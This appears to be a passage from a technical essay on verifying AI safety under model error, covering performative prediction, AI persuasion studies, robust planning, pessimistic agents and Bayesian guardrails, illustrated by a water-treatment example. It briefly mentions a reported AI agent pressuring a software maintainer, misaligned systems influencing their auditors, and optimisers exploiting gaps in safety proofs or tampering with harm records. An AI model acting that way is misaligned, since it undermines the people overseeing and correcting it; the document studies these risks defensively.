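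$$\theta_{PS} = \arg\min_{\theta}\ \mathbb{E}_{Z \sim \mathcal{D}(\theta_{PS})}\,\ell(Z;\theta).$$

If developers retrain a stable model on the new data, they get the same model back.

The distribution map is *$\varepsilon$-sensitive* if, for any two models $\theta$ and $\theta'$,

$$W_1\big(\mathcal{D}(\theta), \mathcal{D}(\theta')\big) \le \varepsilon\,\|\theta - \theta'\|.$$

The distance $W_1$ is the least work needed to turn one distribution into the other, where work is the amount of probability moved times the distance it moves. A small $\varepsilon$ means that people react only a little when the model changes slightly.

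Two further numbers describe the loss. The loss curves upwards around its minimum at least as sharply as $\gamma$ specifies, and $\beta$ limits how quickly its slope can change when the parameters or the data change. Perdomo and colleagues prove that repeated retraining converges to a single stable model if

$$\varepsilon < \frac{\gamma}{\beta}.$$

Each round of retraining multiplies the distance from the stable model by at most $\varepsilon\beta/\gamma$, so the condition requires this factor to be below 1, as with $g$. If the condition fails, retraining may never settle. In one of their examples, the outcome is 0 if the model predicts at least 0.5 and 1 if it predicts less, so the retrained predictions alternate between 1 and 0 forever and are always wrong. A traffic service would be in this position if every driver avoided the roads that it predicted would be busy.

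Perdomo and colleagues also analyze a biased coin, which bank lending can illustrate. Suppose a bank lends to a riskier group ($X = 1$) and a safer group ($X = -1$). It predicts that a borrower's chance of default is $0.5 + \theta X$, and it charges more interest when the prediction is higher, which makes repayment harder. The true chance of default is $0.5 + 0.2X + 0.2\theta X$, so when the bank retrains, the new value of $\theta$ that best fits the current data is $0.2 + 0.2\theta$. If the bank starts by giving everyone the same prediction ($\theta = 0$) and then retrains, the riskier group's figures change as follows.

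| Model | $\theta$ | Predicted defaults | Actual defaults |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 0 | 50% | 70% |
| After one retraining | 0.2 | 70% | 74% |
| After two | 0.24 | 74% | 74.8% |
| After three | 0.248 | 74.8% | 74.96% |
| Stable | 0.25 | 75% | 75% |

The stable model's predictions are exactly right, so the bank's records show no error. But 5 in every 100 riskier borrowers now default because of the predictions, while defaults in the safer group fall from 30 to 25 percent. Retraining hides the harm from anyone who checks the model only by comparing its predictions with the data.

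The model with $\theta = 1/3$ is more accurate than the stable one. With it, the bank predicts that 83.3 percent of the riskier group will default, and 76.7 percent do. That prediction is further off than the stable model's, but the average squared error over both groups falls from 0.1875 to 0.1833 because the outcomes have become easier to predict. A system that optimised only for accuracy would therefore push more of these borrowers into default than the stable model does.

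Similar loops occur when developers train language models on text that earlier models wrote. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) cites findings that repeating this training can make the models degenerate, but that adding real data can stabilise them.

### Reactions that the data do not record

One assumption of the theory that matters for safety is that the map $\mathcal{D}$ stays the same over time, so the same model always produces the same distribution. Drivers who become bolder as they get used to autonomous cars break this assumption even if nobody changes the software.

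The theory also assumes that the variables in $Z$ can express the reaction. If the bank records only incomes and defaults, and some borrowers stop buying medicine to keep up their payments, $\varepsilon$ doesn't measure this change. The bank can meet the convergence condition and find a stable model while those borrowers become ill.

The same can happen at the water plant. Suppose the town discovers the lead and the plant goes back to disinfectant A. The yearly chance of harm, as the plant defines it, returns to 0.02. But some residents no longer trust the tap and drink from old, untested private wells. This reaction doesn't change the plant's by-product measurements, so their sensitivity to it is zero. Illness from the wells is a missing variable because the model's states describe only the plant's own water.

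Perdomo and colleagues also expect that the decision-maker usually will not know the map. Developers have to estimate how strongly people will react to a system from similar cases, or deploy it and observe the reaction.

### Systems that talk to people

The walkers on the bridge reacted to a single physical movement. An AI system that talks with people can affect what they believe and decide, and can adapt each message to their last reply.

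Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) measured part of this effect in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*. They ran four experiments with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 participants. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a British policy position from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI system or a human persuader without being told which, and rated their agreement again. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The human persuaders included debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and the best performers could win up to £1,000.

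| Human persuaders | Their effect on agreement (points) | The AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The coached debaters had practised against the AI and seen what it would have written in their place. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, and professional canvassers raised it by 7 pence.

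The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it can supply. It wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters averaged 54 words and took about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues restricted the AI to the length and speed of human messages, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Across groups of persuaders, the number of checkable claims in a conversation strongly predicted how far opinions moved. Inaccurate claims were about as strongly associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people seemed largely unable to tell them apart. Forbidding an AI system to state falsehoods would therefore prevent one kind of harm but might leave most of its influence intact.

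The effects faded. Among people who answered again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. In the donation experiment, neither effect was detectable after four and a half months. The participants were paid volunteers talking to strangers, and the stakes were low, so the experiments don't show that an AI system could talk most people into something dangerous. But a temporary effect is enough to influence a decision made soon after the conversation, and nobody yet knows whether repeated conversations make the effect last.

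In August 2026, the UK AI Security Institute reported a case in which an AI agent put social pressure on a software maintainer.

Persuasion could also weaken the safety scheme. Hackenburg and colleagues mention the concern that misaligned AI systems might influence the people who audit them. If an AI system can talk to the people who set its safety specification or audit its world model, it could cause harm by influencing them. The proof does not cover this route to harm unless the world model includes those people.

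### How much of human life to model

Worden (2026), in *AI and World Models*, argues that a world model used to veto an AI system's harmful actions must include people's social and mental lives, because the system's unforeseen consequences affect those lives as much as they affect the physical world. He says the model should also predict what users will think of the system's answers, since people readily attribute beliefs and feelings to anything that can hold a conversation.

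The cases above support his claim about what a model can miss, and he also explains why the missing part is so hard to supply. A good theory in physics accounts for a lot of data with a few assumptions, and physicists know roughly where it stops working. Theories of society have vague limits and are rarely precise enough to predict what people will do. Intuition isn't a reliable substitute, because people are often wrong even about what others think of them.

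A model of human behaviour short enough for auditors to read will omit most of what influences people. A neural network trained on records of human behaviour might predict more accurately, but nobody could audit it in the same way. The Lucas critique also applies to it, because the records predate people's exposure to the new system.

Worden suggests using broad probability distributions to represent how little anyone knows, which would make the veto more cautious. Dalrymple and colleagues would rather leave much of human behaviour unspecified in the model. Broad distributions, however, cover only the reactions that somebody has thought to include. If they give every conversation some chance of a terrible outcome, a strict safety limit will forbid all conversation.

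Arup avoided this difficulty because it only had to limit one physical effect of the crowd, which it could measure directly. The effect also had a natural maximum, because above about 1.8 people per square metre, walkers get in each other's way and push less. Persuasion has no known natural maximum, but developers can limit some of its causes. The restricted AI in the experiments was no more persuasive than a coached debater, and Hackenburg and colleagues achieved this without any model of how people change their minds. However, their restriction applied to each conversation separately, and an AI system can hold millions at once.

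## Worst-case reasoning over a set of models

Engineers who distrust a single world model can reason with several at once. They collect the models they are unwilling to rule out into an *ambiguity set* and work out how each action would turn out under every model in the set. The *maximin* rule then picks the action whose worst result is best. For example, a farmer might expect rice to yield 10 tonnes in a wet year and 1 in a dry year, and millet to yield 4 tonnes in a wet year and 3 in a dry one. Maximin picks millet because its worst yield is 3 tonnes, compared with 1 for rice. The farmer doesn't need to estimate the chance of rain to apply the rule.

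Write $\mathcal{M}$ for the ambiguity set. If the real world $W$ is one of its members, then

$$P_W(H \mid \pi) \le \max_{M \in \mathcal{M}} P_M(H \mid \pi),$$

so a limit that holds under the worst model also holds in reality. Engineers therefore only have to include a model that does not understate the harm, and don't need to know which one it is.

### Plans with many steps

In a *Markov decision process*, a standard model of planning, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and the action. Analysts often estimate these probabilities from records, and errors in the estimates can make the resulting plan much worse. Iyengar (2002), in *Robust dynamic programming*, therefore gives each state $s$ and action $a$ a whole set $\mathcal{P}(s,a)$ of possible probabilities for the next state. The planner plays against an imaginary opponent, "nature", who picks the worst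 member of the set:

$$V(s) = \max_a \min_{p \in \mathcal{P}(s,a)} \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim p}\big[r(s,a,s') + \lambda V(s')\big].$$

This is the robust version of the Bellman equation, the basic equation of step-by-step planning. $V(s)$ is the best value the planner can guarantee from state $s$, $r$ is the reward for one step, and $\lambda$, a number between 0 and 1, discounts later rewards. To solve the equation, a computer starts with any guess for $V$ and repeatedly applies the right-hand side. Each application multiplies the largest error by at most $\lambda$. Iyengar credits Nilim and El Ghaoui with showing that, for several useful kinds of set, solving the robust equation takes only modestly more computation than ordinary planning.

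The equation assumes *rectangularity*, which means that nature's choice for one state and action never limits its later choices. Suppose a town's pipes are all lead or all plastic. One disinfectant causes harm with probability 0.3 a year, but only in lead pipes, and another does so only in plastic pipes. A plant that uses each for one year faces one dangerous year, so the chance of harm is 0.3. Under rectangularity, nature can choose lead pipes in the first year and plastic ones in the second, which raises the chance of harm to 1 − 0.7² = 0.51.

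Real pipes don't change like that, and Iyengar accepts that the assumption is not always appropriate. It at least errs on the side of safety, because the worst case is taken over every consistent choice as well as the inconsistent ones. But the planner may reject plans that are actually safe.

### Which models belong in the set

A common method is to start from one central model and include everything within some distance of it. Iyengar measures the distance by relative entropy, another name for the KL divergence. If the central model gives harm a probability of $q$, his formula for the worst case within a radius of $t$ becomes

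$$\inf_{\eta > 0} \left\{ t\eta + \eta \ln\left(1 - q + q\,e^{1/\eta}\right) \right\}.$$

If $q$ is zero, the logarithm is zero too, and the remaining term $t\eta$ can be made arbitrarily small, so the worst case is zero at every radius. Every model in the set therefore assigns probability zero to any event that has probability zero under the central model.

Other distances don't have this limitation. The *total-variation* distance between two models is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to any event. Within a radius of $r$, the worst case is $q + r$, capped at 1, even if $q$ is zero. A *Wasserstein* set, which uses the least-work distance $W_1$ from performative prediction, can also include models that give probability to an outcome the central model rules out, but moving probability there uses more of the radius if that outcome is far from the likely ones.

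The models in all of these sets differ only in how they distribute probability among states already written down. In the missing-variable version of the water plant, the model is right about by-products, so even a set of radius zero contains the truth about them. A wider set adds models in which by-products are worse, but no model in which the water contains lead.

### The water plant with a wider set

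In the missing-route version, the model has a variable for illness, so a wide enough set can include the truth. For disinfectant B, the relative entropy between the true figure of 0.3007 and the model's 0.001 is

$$0.3007 \ln\frac{0.3007}{0.001} + 0.6993 \ln\frac{0.6993}{0.999} \approx 1.47 \text{ nats}.$$

(A nat is the unit that goes with natural logarithms, about 1.44 bits.) The verifier would reject B at a much smaller radius than this, since a radius of just over 0.014 nats puts B's worst case above the limit of 0.01. But it rejects disinfectant A at any radius, because A's central figure of 0.02 is over the limit, and the town still needs a disinfectant. If the engineers use maximin to choose the less bad option, they get the following results.

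| Kind of set | Radius | Worst case for A | Worst case for B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative entropy | 1.47 nats | 0.55 | 0.3007 |
| Total variation | 0.2997 | 0.3197 | 0.3007 |

The rule still prefers B, although the true chance of illness under A is only 0.02. Using a different radius for both options would not rank A first, because the worst case rises with the central figure, and A's central figure is higher. The engineers have applied the same level of distrust to a disinfectant they know well and one they have never used.

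They could instead base the radius on their records, as Iyengar proposes. For an outcome with two possible values, a radius of roughly $1.92/n$ nats after $n$ observations gives a set that contains the true probability with about 95 percent confidence. Suppose the plant has 50 years of records for A, with one bad year. A's radius is 0.038 nats and its worst case is about 0.07. B has no records, so nothing limits its radius and its worst case is 1, which means A is now the maximin choice.

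This success depends on which records people count. Suppose B's manufacturer supplies a thousand yearly records, also with one bad year, from towns with plastic pipes. If the engineers treat these as records of their own town, B's radius shrinks to 0.0019 nats and its worst case is about 0.0035. The verifier then certifies B, and maximin ranks it far above A. Iyengar's radius assumes that the sample comes from the process the planner will face and allows only for chance variation in it, so it doesn't account for the difference in pipes between those towns and the engineers' own.

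Cohen and Hutter (2020) raise a related objection to robust decision processes in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*. These methods assume that planners already know the approximate probabilities of each action's outcomes in every state. To learn these probabilities, someone would have to observe every kind of failure the methods are supposed to prevent.

### When every action might be fatal

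The engineers could keep widening the set until they felt sure that it contained the real world. Eventually it would include a world where B poisons everyone, a world where A poisons everyone for the first time next year, and a world where untreated water causes an epidemic. Every option would then have a worst case of 1, so maximin would rank them all equally. The rule would not be cautious in this situation, because a computer that breaks ties arbitrarily may well choose B.

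The limit of this process is Level 5 on the world-model scale of Dalrymple and colleagues, where a specification must hold in every possible world. A verifier at that level would reject every way of running the water plant, including closing it. The claims that could pass are mostly about computation, for example that a program returns a sorted list whenever a machine runs it correctly.

The engineers could break the tie by assigning a probability to each fatal world, but maximin was supposed to work without such probabilities. Otherwise they have to leave some worlds out of the set. The set must be large enough to include the true world and small enough that at least one useful action passes the worst-case test, and such a set may not exist.

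### The hope that some model sees the harm

Davidad's open agency plan depends on finding such a set. Nate Soares, an AI safety researcher, restated the plan in a comment on the draft, using a standard thought experiment. In it, an AI system has to put two strawberries on a plate, identical at the cellular level but not at the molecular level, and do nothing else of consequence. Under the plan, people would write a world model with many levels, from quantum chemistry up to strawberries, and interpret it as a convex set of models. They would then look for a policy that, under every model in the set, very probably does the task and has no other high-level effect.

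As Soares describes the key hope, any hidden harm should appear in at least one model in the set, so that the proof fails. But the set should also keep enough ordinary probability that a policy does not have to survive absurdly unlikely events, such as the worst possible random motion of molecules.

Soares thought much of the plan depended on striking this balance. He argued that if it can be done, there should be a much smaller example, ideally a toy problem where one can easily see that the only policies that pass optimise in some new, milder way. He reported that davidad agreed and intended to produce one. He also warned that any system capable of finding the policy would put adversarial pressure on the theorem, since it would in effect be searching for whatever the models failed to rule out.

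Convexity alone does not reveal hidden harm. A convex set contains every weighted average of its members, but the probability of harm under an average of models is the average of their probabilities, so it can't exceed the highest of them. An average can therefore reveal a harm only if at least one of the models in it already does.

Combining *parts* of models is more useful. Suppose a chemist knows that B dissolves the crust in lead pipes but assumes that the town has plastic ones. A surveyor knows that the pipes are lead but assumes that B doesn't react with them. Both of their models give illness under B a probability of 0.001, and so does every average of the two. If we also allow models that combine the chemistry from one with the pipes from the other, the worst-case probability is 0.3007. The same freedom to mix models made rectangular sets too pessimistic about changing pipes, but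 here it reveals a real danger that neither expert had noticed. It can do this only because each expert's model contains half of the causal route to illness.

### The pessimistic agent

Cohen and Hutter use evidence to decide which models belong in the set. Their agent is a reinforcement learner, a system that chooses actions to collect reward. It starts with a prior probability for each model in a large class and updates these by Bayes' rule. At every step, it selects the most probable models until their combined probability exceeds $\beta$, then follows the policy whose worst-case reward across those models is highest. A trusted *mentor*, perhaps a person, can act in its place. The agent hands over control with some probability if the mentor might do much better. It always does so if every policy has a worst case of zero, the lowest possible reward, so it asks for help instead of choosing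 arbitrarily when every action might be fatal.

The main safety theorem concerns events that have never happened before. Let $E$ be such an event, $\mu$ the true world and $w(\mu)$ its prior probability. The agent never causes $E$ for the first time, except perhaps on a step chosen by the mentor, with probability at least

$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\,w(\mu)}.$$

The proof uses a companion model that behaves exactly like the true world $\mu$ until $E$ happens, then gives zero reward forever. Until then, no observation can distinguish the two, so the companion keeps a constant fraction $c_E$ of the true world's probability. If $\beta$ is close enough to 1, the companion stays in the agent's set. Any action that would cause $E$ then has a worst case of zero, so the agent either prefers another action or defers to the mentor.

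The designers don't have to describe $E$, or even think of it. But the agent may have to be extremely pessimistic. If $c_E$ is 0.001 and $w(\mu)$ is one in a million, a 99 percent guarantee requires $1-\beta$ to be at most $10^{-11}$. Cohen and Hutter point out that the mentor could act first while the agent learns. If this learning raised the probability of the true world to a half, $1-\beta$ could be as large as $5 \times 10^{-6}$.

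This approach handles the water plant better than the fixed-radius sets do. Let $E$ be the event that the plant uses disinfectant B. A sufficiently pessimistic agent will very probably not cause $E$ unless the mentor does so first. It can avoid B even if no model has a variable for lead, because the class contains a world in which using B brings zero reward for no stated reason. The same reasoning applies to other new chemicals. The agent also probably never takes an action that the mentor would never take, which is similar to keeping a system near a reference policy.

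The theorem does not help if the mentor makes the mistake, as Washington's water authority did. It also covers only events that a computer can identify from the record of the agent's actions and observations. If workmen replaced the pipes and nobody recorded it, a familiar disinfectant could become dangerous without any recognisable new event. Almost every action is also new under some description, such as "treating water on a Tuesday after exactly 412 dry days". For a given $\beta$, the theorem protects only against events whose companion worlds have enough prior probability, so the prior determines which kinds of novelty count.

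Harm can also build up from many ordinary steps. In one of Cohen and Hutter's examples, the mentor chooses between heads and tails by tossing a fair coin, but heads earns twice the reward. The agent learns to choose heads more than half the time, so an observer who suspects a slight bias towards heads will eventually become 99 percent certain of it, however pessimistic the agent is. If the mentor had chosen every time, this would probably never have happened. With $\beta$ close to 1, the mentor probably takes the step that finally convinces the observer, so the theorem is still true, even though the observer's certainty comes mostly from the agent's choices.

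### Where the pessimistic agent needs the truth

The theorem requires *realizability*, the assumption that the true world is among the agent's hypotheses. If $w(\mu)$ is zero, the bound guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter suggest a class so broad, roughly every world that a computer program could simulate, that the assumption seems harmless. Nobody can compute with that class, and a practical agent would need a smaller one that might leave out the real world. (Infra-Bayesian learning theory tries to do without the assumption.)

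For a finite class, however, part of the safety argument holds without realizability. Suppose there are $N$ ordinary models, each with a companion for $E$ that has $c$ times its probability. As long as at least one ordinary model gives nonzero probability to what has happened so far, the most probable ordinary model always has at least $1/(N(1+c))$ of the total probability, so its companion has at least $c/(N(1+c))$. If $1-\beta$ is smaller than that, a companion is always in the set, and the agent will not cause $E$ even if all $N$ models are wrong.

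The agent still needs realizability to be useful. Cohen and Hutter also prove that the agent eventually earns at least as much reward as the mentor, and that the probability of asking for help falls towards zero. Both proofs rely on the agent's leading models coming to agree with the true world. If all of its models are wrong, the agent may avoid $E$ only by asking for help forever.

### A cautious Bayesian oracle

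*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) proposes a guardrail that estimates the risk of another system's actions and blocks those that are too dangerous. It compares the problem to a committee whose members have different theories, one of which is correct. Nobody knows which one, and the majority may be wrong, but the highest estimate of harm from any member is at least as high as the correct one.

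To avoid listening to every far-fetched theory, the guardrail ranks them by probability given the data. It keeps a theory $\tau$ if it has at least a fraction $\alpha$ of the combined probability of itself and all the theories ranked above it. Let $\tau^*$ be the true theory and $P(\tau^*)$ its prior probability. Bengio and colleagues prove that if $\alpha < \delta P(\tau^*)$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$, at every step and for every proposed action $x$,

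$$P(H \mid x, \tau^*) \le \max_{\tau\ \text{kept}} P(H \mid x, \tau).$$

At the water plant, suppose the guardrail assigns a probability of 0.01 to the theory that B reacts with the pipes and 0.99 to the theory that it doesn't. An ordinary Bayesian average puts the chance of harm under B at 0.99 × 0.001 + 0.01 × 0.3007, or about 0.004, which is within the limit of 0.01. For its bound to hold with 95 percent probability, the cautious guardrail needs an $\alpha$ below 0.0005. With an $\alpha$ that small, it keeps the pipe theory, raises the estimate to 0.3007 and blocks B. More data from the years under A would not change these results, since both theories fit that data equally well. But if nobody had thought of the pipe theory, its probability would be zero, and the guardrail would give the same estimate as the original model, 0.001.

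Bengio and colleagues tested the idea in a small simulation where an agent repeatedly chose among ten actions and the game ended in an explosion if the reward was too high. The simulation used up to 1,024 theories, all equally probable at the start, and the true one was always among them, so realizability was guaranteed. With $\alpha$ near 0, the guardrail blocked almost everything, so explosions were rare and the agent earned little reward. With $\alpha$ near 1, the guardrail rarely blocked anything, explosions were frequent, and it usually underestimated the risk of actions whose true harm probability was 0.5. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as an ordinary Bayesian average, sometimes a little better and sometimes worse.

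A version of the theorem also holds for data that are independent draws from a fixed source. In that version, the guardrail eventually needs only the theory with the highest product of probability and predicted harm, though the theorem does not specify how much data this takes. If the true theory is missing from the set, the Bayesian probabilities can still concentrate on the theories closest to it in relative entropy. But the bound on harm does not follow, because a theory can be very close on average and still badly understate a rare catastrophe.

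Records of harm cause a further problem, because one theory may predict when harm occurs and another when somebody *records* it. Both fit the data equally well until the first harm goes unrecorded, after which the data favour the theory about records. If the lead at the water plant went unrecorded from the first day, each year of data would shift the guardrail further toward the wrong theory. As a partial remedy for deliberate interference, Bengio and colleagues suggest counting tampering with the records as harm.

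They acknowledge that a complete theory of everything relevant would be too large to use. One of their open problems is to derive similar bounds from partial explanations, like the stories people tell themselves about what might go wrong. Doing so might also remove the need for a single theory that describes the whole world correctly.

### Ambiguity and misspecification

Economists distinguish between doubt about which model in a set is correct and doubt about whether any of them is. *Self-Confirming Equilibrium under Model Misspecification* (2026) calls the first *ambiguity* and the second *misspecification*. The guarantees for the maximin rule and the Bayesian oracle cover only ambiguity, since they assume that the correct model is in the set.

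Cerreia-Vioglio, Hansen and colleagues (2020), in *Making Decisions under Model Misspecification*, developed a decision rule for both. The decision-maker starts with a set $Q$ of *structured* models, which have some scientific or practical justification. *Unstructured* models have none, and are there only to represent ways in which the structured ones could be wrong. In the simplest version of the rule, an action $f$ with utility $u(f)$ has the value

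$$V(f) = \min_{p} \Big\{ \mathbb{E}_p[u(f)] + \kappa \min_{q \in Q} D_{KL}(p \,\|\, q) \Big\}.$$

The rule takes the worst case over all models $p$, with a penalty that grows with the distance from $p$ to the nearest structured model in $Q$. The unstructured models form what Cerreia-Vioglio and colleagues call a "protective belt" around $Q$. A smaller $\kappa$ lowers the penalty and represents more fear of misspecification. As $\kappa$ goes to infinity, the rule becomes ordinary maximin over $Q$.

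This removes the sharp boundary of an ambiguity set, but it does not help the water plant. If a year with illness has a utility of −1 and a healthy year 0, an action with a central harm probability of $q$ has the value $-\kappa \ln(1 - q + q\,e^{1/\kappa})$. The value falls as $q$ rises, so B scores higher than A for every $\kappa$. At $\kappa = 0.165$, for example, B scores about −0.06 and A about −0.37. As with a common radius, the rule makes the same allowance for model error with the old disinfectant as with the new one.

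The rule also has the same limits as the ambiguity sets. With relative entropy, it leaves out any outcome that all the structured models rule out, and with other distances it still covers only the states on a fixed list. Bocconi University's *When models are wrong*, a plain-language account of the work, describes misspecified models as ones that don't include all the variables needed to represent reality. The rule can allow for a missing variable that changes the probabilities of states on the list. It can therefore allow for lead when the model records illness, but not when the model records only by-products.

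## Imprecise probabilities and partial models

The engineers at the water plant have used disinfectant A for decades and have never used disinfectant B, but a single radius around their model did not show this difference. *Imprecise probability*, a theory that uses ranges of probability instead of exact figures, lets them choose a narrow range where they know a lot and a wide one where they know little. They can also state a hypothesis about one part of the world and leave the rest open.

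### Lower and upper probabilities

A *credal set* is a set of probability distributions that represents what a person believes. It is convex, and it is also closed, so it includes its own boundary. Kosoy and Pathak (2026), in *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, trace the name to Isaac Levi and the general theory to Peter Walley, who published a book on it in 1991. For an event $E$ and a credal set $K$, the lower and upper probabilities are

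$$\underline{P}(E) = \min_{P \in K} P(E), \qquad \overline{P}(E) = \max_{P \in K} P(E).$$

Suppose someone learns that at most 25 of the 100 balls in the urn of unknown mixture are black. Her probability range for drawing a black ball shrinks from [0, 1] to [0, 0.25].

Walley interpreted the lower and upper probabilities as prices. For a ticket that pays £1 if the ball is black, the lower probability is the most she would pay, and the upper probability is the least she would sell it for. Here those prices are zero and 25p, and between them she neither buys nor sells.

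Ranges also explain why many people would rather bet on an urn with 50 balls of each colour than on one with an unknown mixture, whichever colour wins the prize. *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) points out that a Bayesian cannot explain this preference, because symmetry gives each colour a probability of a half in the unknown urn too. With a credal set, each colour has a lower probability of 0 in the unknown urn and 0.5 in the known one, so a maximin chooser prefers the known urn.

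### A hypothesis about every other bit

A credal set can also represent a hypothesis that covers only part of the world. Vanessa Kosoy, a mathematician who works on AI alignment, illustrated this on the podcast AXRP (2021) with an endless sequence of bits. One hypothesis might be that every even-numbered bit is 0. Its credal set contains every distribution in which the even bits are certain to be 0, with no restriction on the odd bits. The lower probability that the tenth bit is 0 is therefore 1. For the eleventh bit, the lower probability is 0 and the upper probability is 1.

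An ordinary Bayesian hypothesis has to predict the odd bits as well, and a mistake there can ruin what the reasoner knows about the even ones. Suppose a reasoner starts with two equally probable hypotheses:

- The even bits are always 0, and the odd bits are fair coin tosses.
- Each even bit is 0 with probability 0.8, and each odd bit is 1 with probability 0.8.

In reality, every even bit is 0 and every odd bit is 1. For each pair of bits, the "coin toss" hypothesis gives the actual result a probability of 1 × 0.5 = 0.5, and its rival gives it 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64. After 100 bits, the evidence favours the rival by about 230,000 to 1. The reasoner now expects one even bit in five to be 1, although none ever has been. The "coin toss" hypothesis was right about the even bits, but she gave it up because it predicted the odd bits badly. The partial hypothesis makes no prediction about the odd bits,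 so they cannot count against it.

AXRP host Daniel Filan asked why a Bayesian couldn't average over the distributions in the credal set. Kosoy answered that any average would again make definite predictions about the odd bits. The reasoner must be able to compute those predictions, but the real odd bits may follow a pattern too complex for it to compute. In AXRP's *Infra-Bayesian Physicalism with Vanessa Kosoy* (2022), she raised a further technical problem with averaging when the space of possibilities is infinite-dimensional.

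Leaving open how an opponent will act can also protect a reasoner. *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* describes two yes-or-no questions, each with an even chance of "yes". A predictor asks one of them, and a correct answer wins $1.10 while a wrong one loses $1. Bob, a Bayesian, thinks the bet is worth 5 cents on average. But the predictor knows what he will answer and asks a question he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob is right about both questions a quarter of the time, so he loses 47.5 cents on average. Ingrid has the same beliefs about the answers but makes no assumption about how the predictor chooses. She declines because, in the worst case, she would lose money by betting.

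### What an infra-Bayesian learner guarantees

Kosoy and Alexander Appel turned partial hypotheses into a theory of learning called *infra-Bayesianism* because they wanted guarantees that do not assume realizability. *Embedded Agency* (2019) explains that this assumption fails for any agent that is part of the world, because the agent is smaller than the world and so cannot hold an exact model of it.

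In Appel and Kosoy (2025), *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*, a learner needs only a hypothesis that is true as far as it goes. For instance, a household robot might predict how objects move with exact probabilities, but describe what people do only by a set of distributions. In each round, the learner picks an action $a$, and nature picks any distribution that the true hypothesis $M$ allows for that action. The learner then sees an outcome $o$ and calculates its reward $r(a,o)$. The best reward that $M$ guarantees per round is

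$$V_M = \max_a \min_{\mu \in M(a)} \mathbb{E}_{o \sim \mu}[r(a,o)],$$

and the learner's *regret* after $T$ rounds is

$$R_T = T\,V_M - \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r(a_t,o_t)\right].$$

Regret compares the learner with someone who knew $M$ from the start and chose the policy with the best worst-case expected reward. If regret over $T$ rounds grows in proportion to $\sqrt{T}$, the average regret per round shrinks towards zero. Several hypotheses can be true at once, and the learner then does about as well as the most favourable of them guarantees.

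This is a much weaker requirement than realizability, but a useful guarantee still needs a hypothesis that is both true and informative. The hypothesis "anything can happen" is always true, but it guarantees only the lowest possible reward. At the water plant, one true and informative hypothesis is that A makes people ill in at most 3 percent of years and that B could do anything. If a low-regret learner's hypothesis class includes this one, people will fall ill in at most about 3 percent of years in the long run, even if none of the learner's hypotheses includes pipes.

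Updating a credal set takes more care than updating a single distribution. *When Do Credal Sets Stabilize?* (2025) lists several rules, including Walley's generalised Bayes rule, which in effect applies Bayes' rule to every distribution in the set. An example from Diffractor and Vanessa, in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence*, shows how this can undo a good plan. A player sees a fair coin land and says "heads" or "tails". She is in one of two worlds and has no probabilities for them:

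- In the "copy" world, she gets 1 point for matching the coin and 0 otherwise.
- In the "reverse" world, she gets half a point whenever the coin lands tails. If it lands heads, she gets 1 point for saying "tails" and 0 for saying "heads".

She averages at least 0.5 points in either world if she plans to always say "tails", but might average only 0.25 if she plans to match the coin. Once the coin has landed heads, however, either answer could earn 0, so she no longer has a reason to keep to the better plan. Infra-Bayesianism avoids this by storing an extra number with each distribution, the value the plan would have earned if the coin had landed the other way. With that number included, "tails" again has the better worst case.

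Appel and Kosoy recently improved the regret bound for a basic form of reinforcement learning from $T^{2/3}$ to roughly $\sqrt{T}$, but their algorithm is too slow to be practical. Kosoy and Pathak found a fast algorithm for a special case, in which each hypothesis is a set of linear equations linking the action to the average outcome. The equations can fix some features of the outcome and leave others free. This algorithm also achieves regret of roughly $\sqrt{T}$, and no learner can do much better. Several slightly more general cases are NP-hard, so they probably have no fast algorithm.

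Practical work has barely begun. In *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) describe their learner as the first proof-of-concept infra-Bayesian learner. They report that it had lower worst-case regret than classical learners. However, it handles only problems with finitely many outcomes and no changing state.

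### Low regret allows dangerous experiments

A learner with low regret still has to experiment. Suppose the plant's class also includes the hypothesis that B causes illness in only one year in a thousand. If that were true and the learner never tried B, it would have about two unnecessary bad years per century indefinitely, so it has to test B to keep its regret low under every hypothesis. In reality, the first bad year would take a little over three years on average to arrive, and it would be strong evidence against the favourable hypothesis.

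A simpler algorithm in Kosoy and Pathak's paper makes this explicit. For each action, it keeps a set of possible outcomes based on what it has seen. If an action's set is empty, the algorithm tries that action. Otherwise, it picks the action with the best worst case within the current sets. This is optimistic, because the sets start out too small and grow only when a new outcome occurs. The algorithm repeats its chosen action for a block of rounds before revising the sets. Over a million rounds, each block lasts 10,000.

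The regret bound limits the total loss from these surprises, which is reasonable if each mistake causes a limited loss and the agent can keep acting afterwards. If the first mistake kills everyone, there are no later rounds in which to make up the loss. Cohen and Hutter's pessimistic agent is safer in this respect because it leaves unprecedented actions to its mentor.

### The water plant with a range for unknown causes

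The engineers can still use credal sets to choose a disinfectant without running experiments. Suppose they add a range for the probability of illness from unmodelled causes, and treat these causes as independent of by-products. They set the range at [0, 0.01] for A, after decades without unexplained illness, and at [0, 1] for B, which has no comparable record.

| | A | B |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of illness from by-products | 0.02 | 0.001 |
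| Range for unmodelled causes | [0, 0.01] | [0, 1] |
| Resulting range for illness | [0.02, 0.0298] | [0.001, 1] |
| True chance of illness | 0.02 | 0.3007 |

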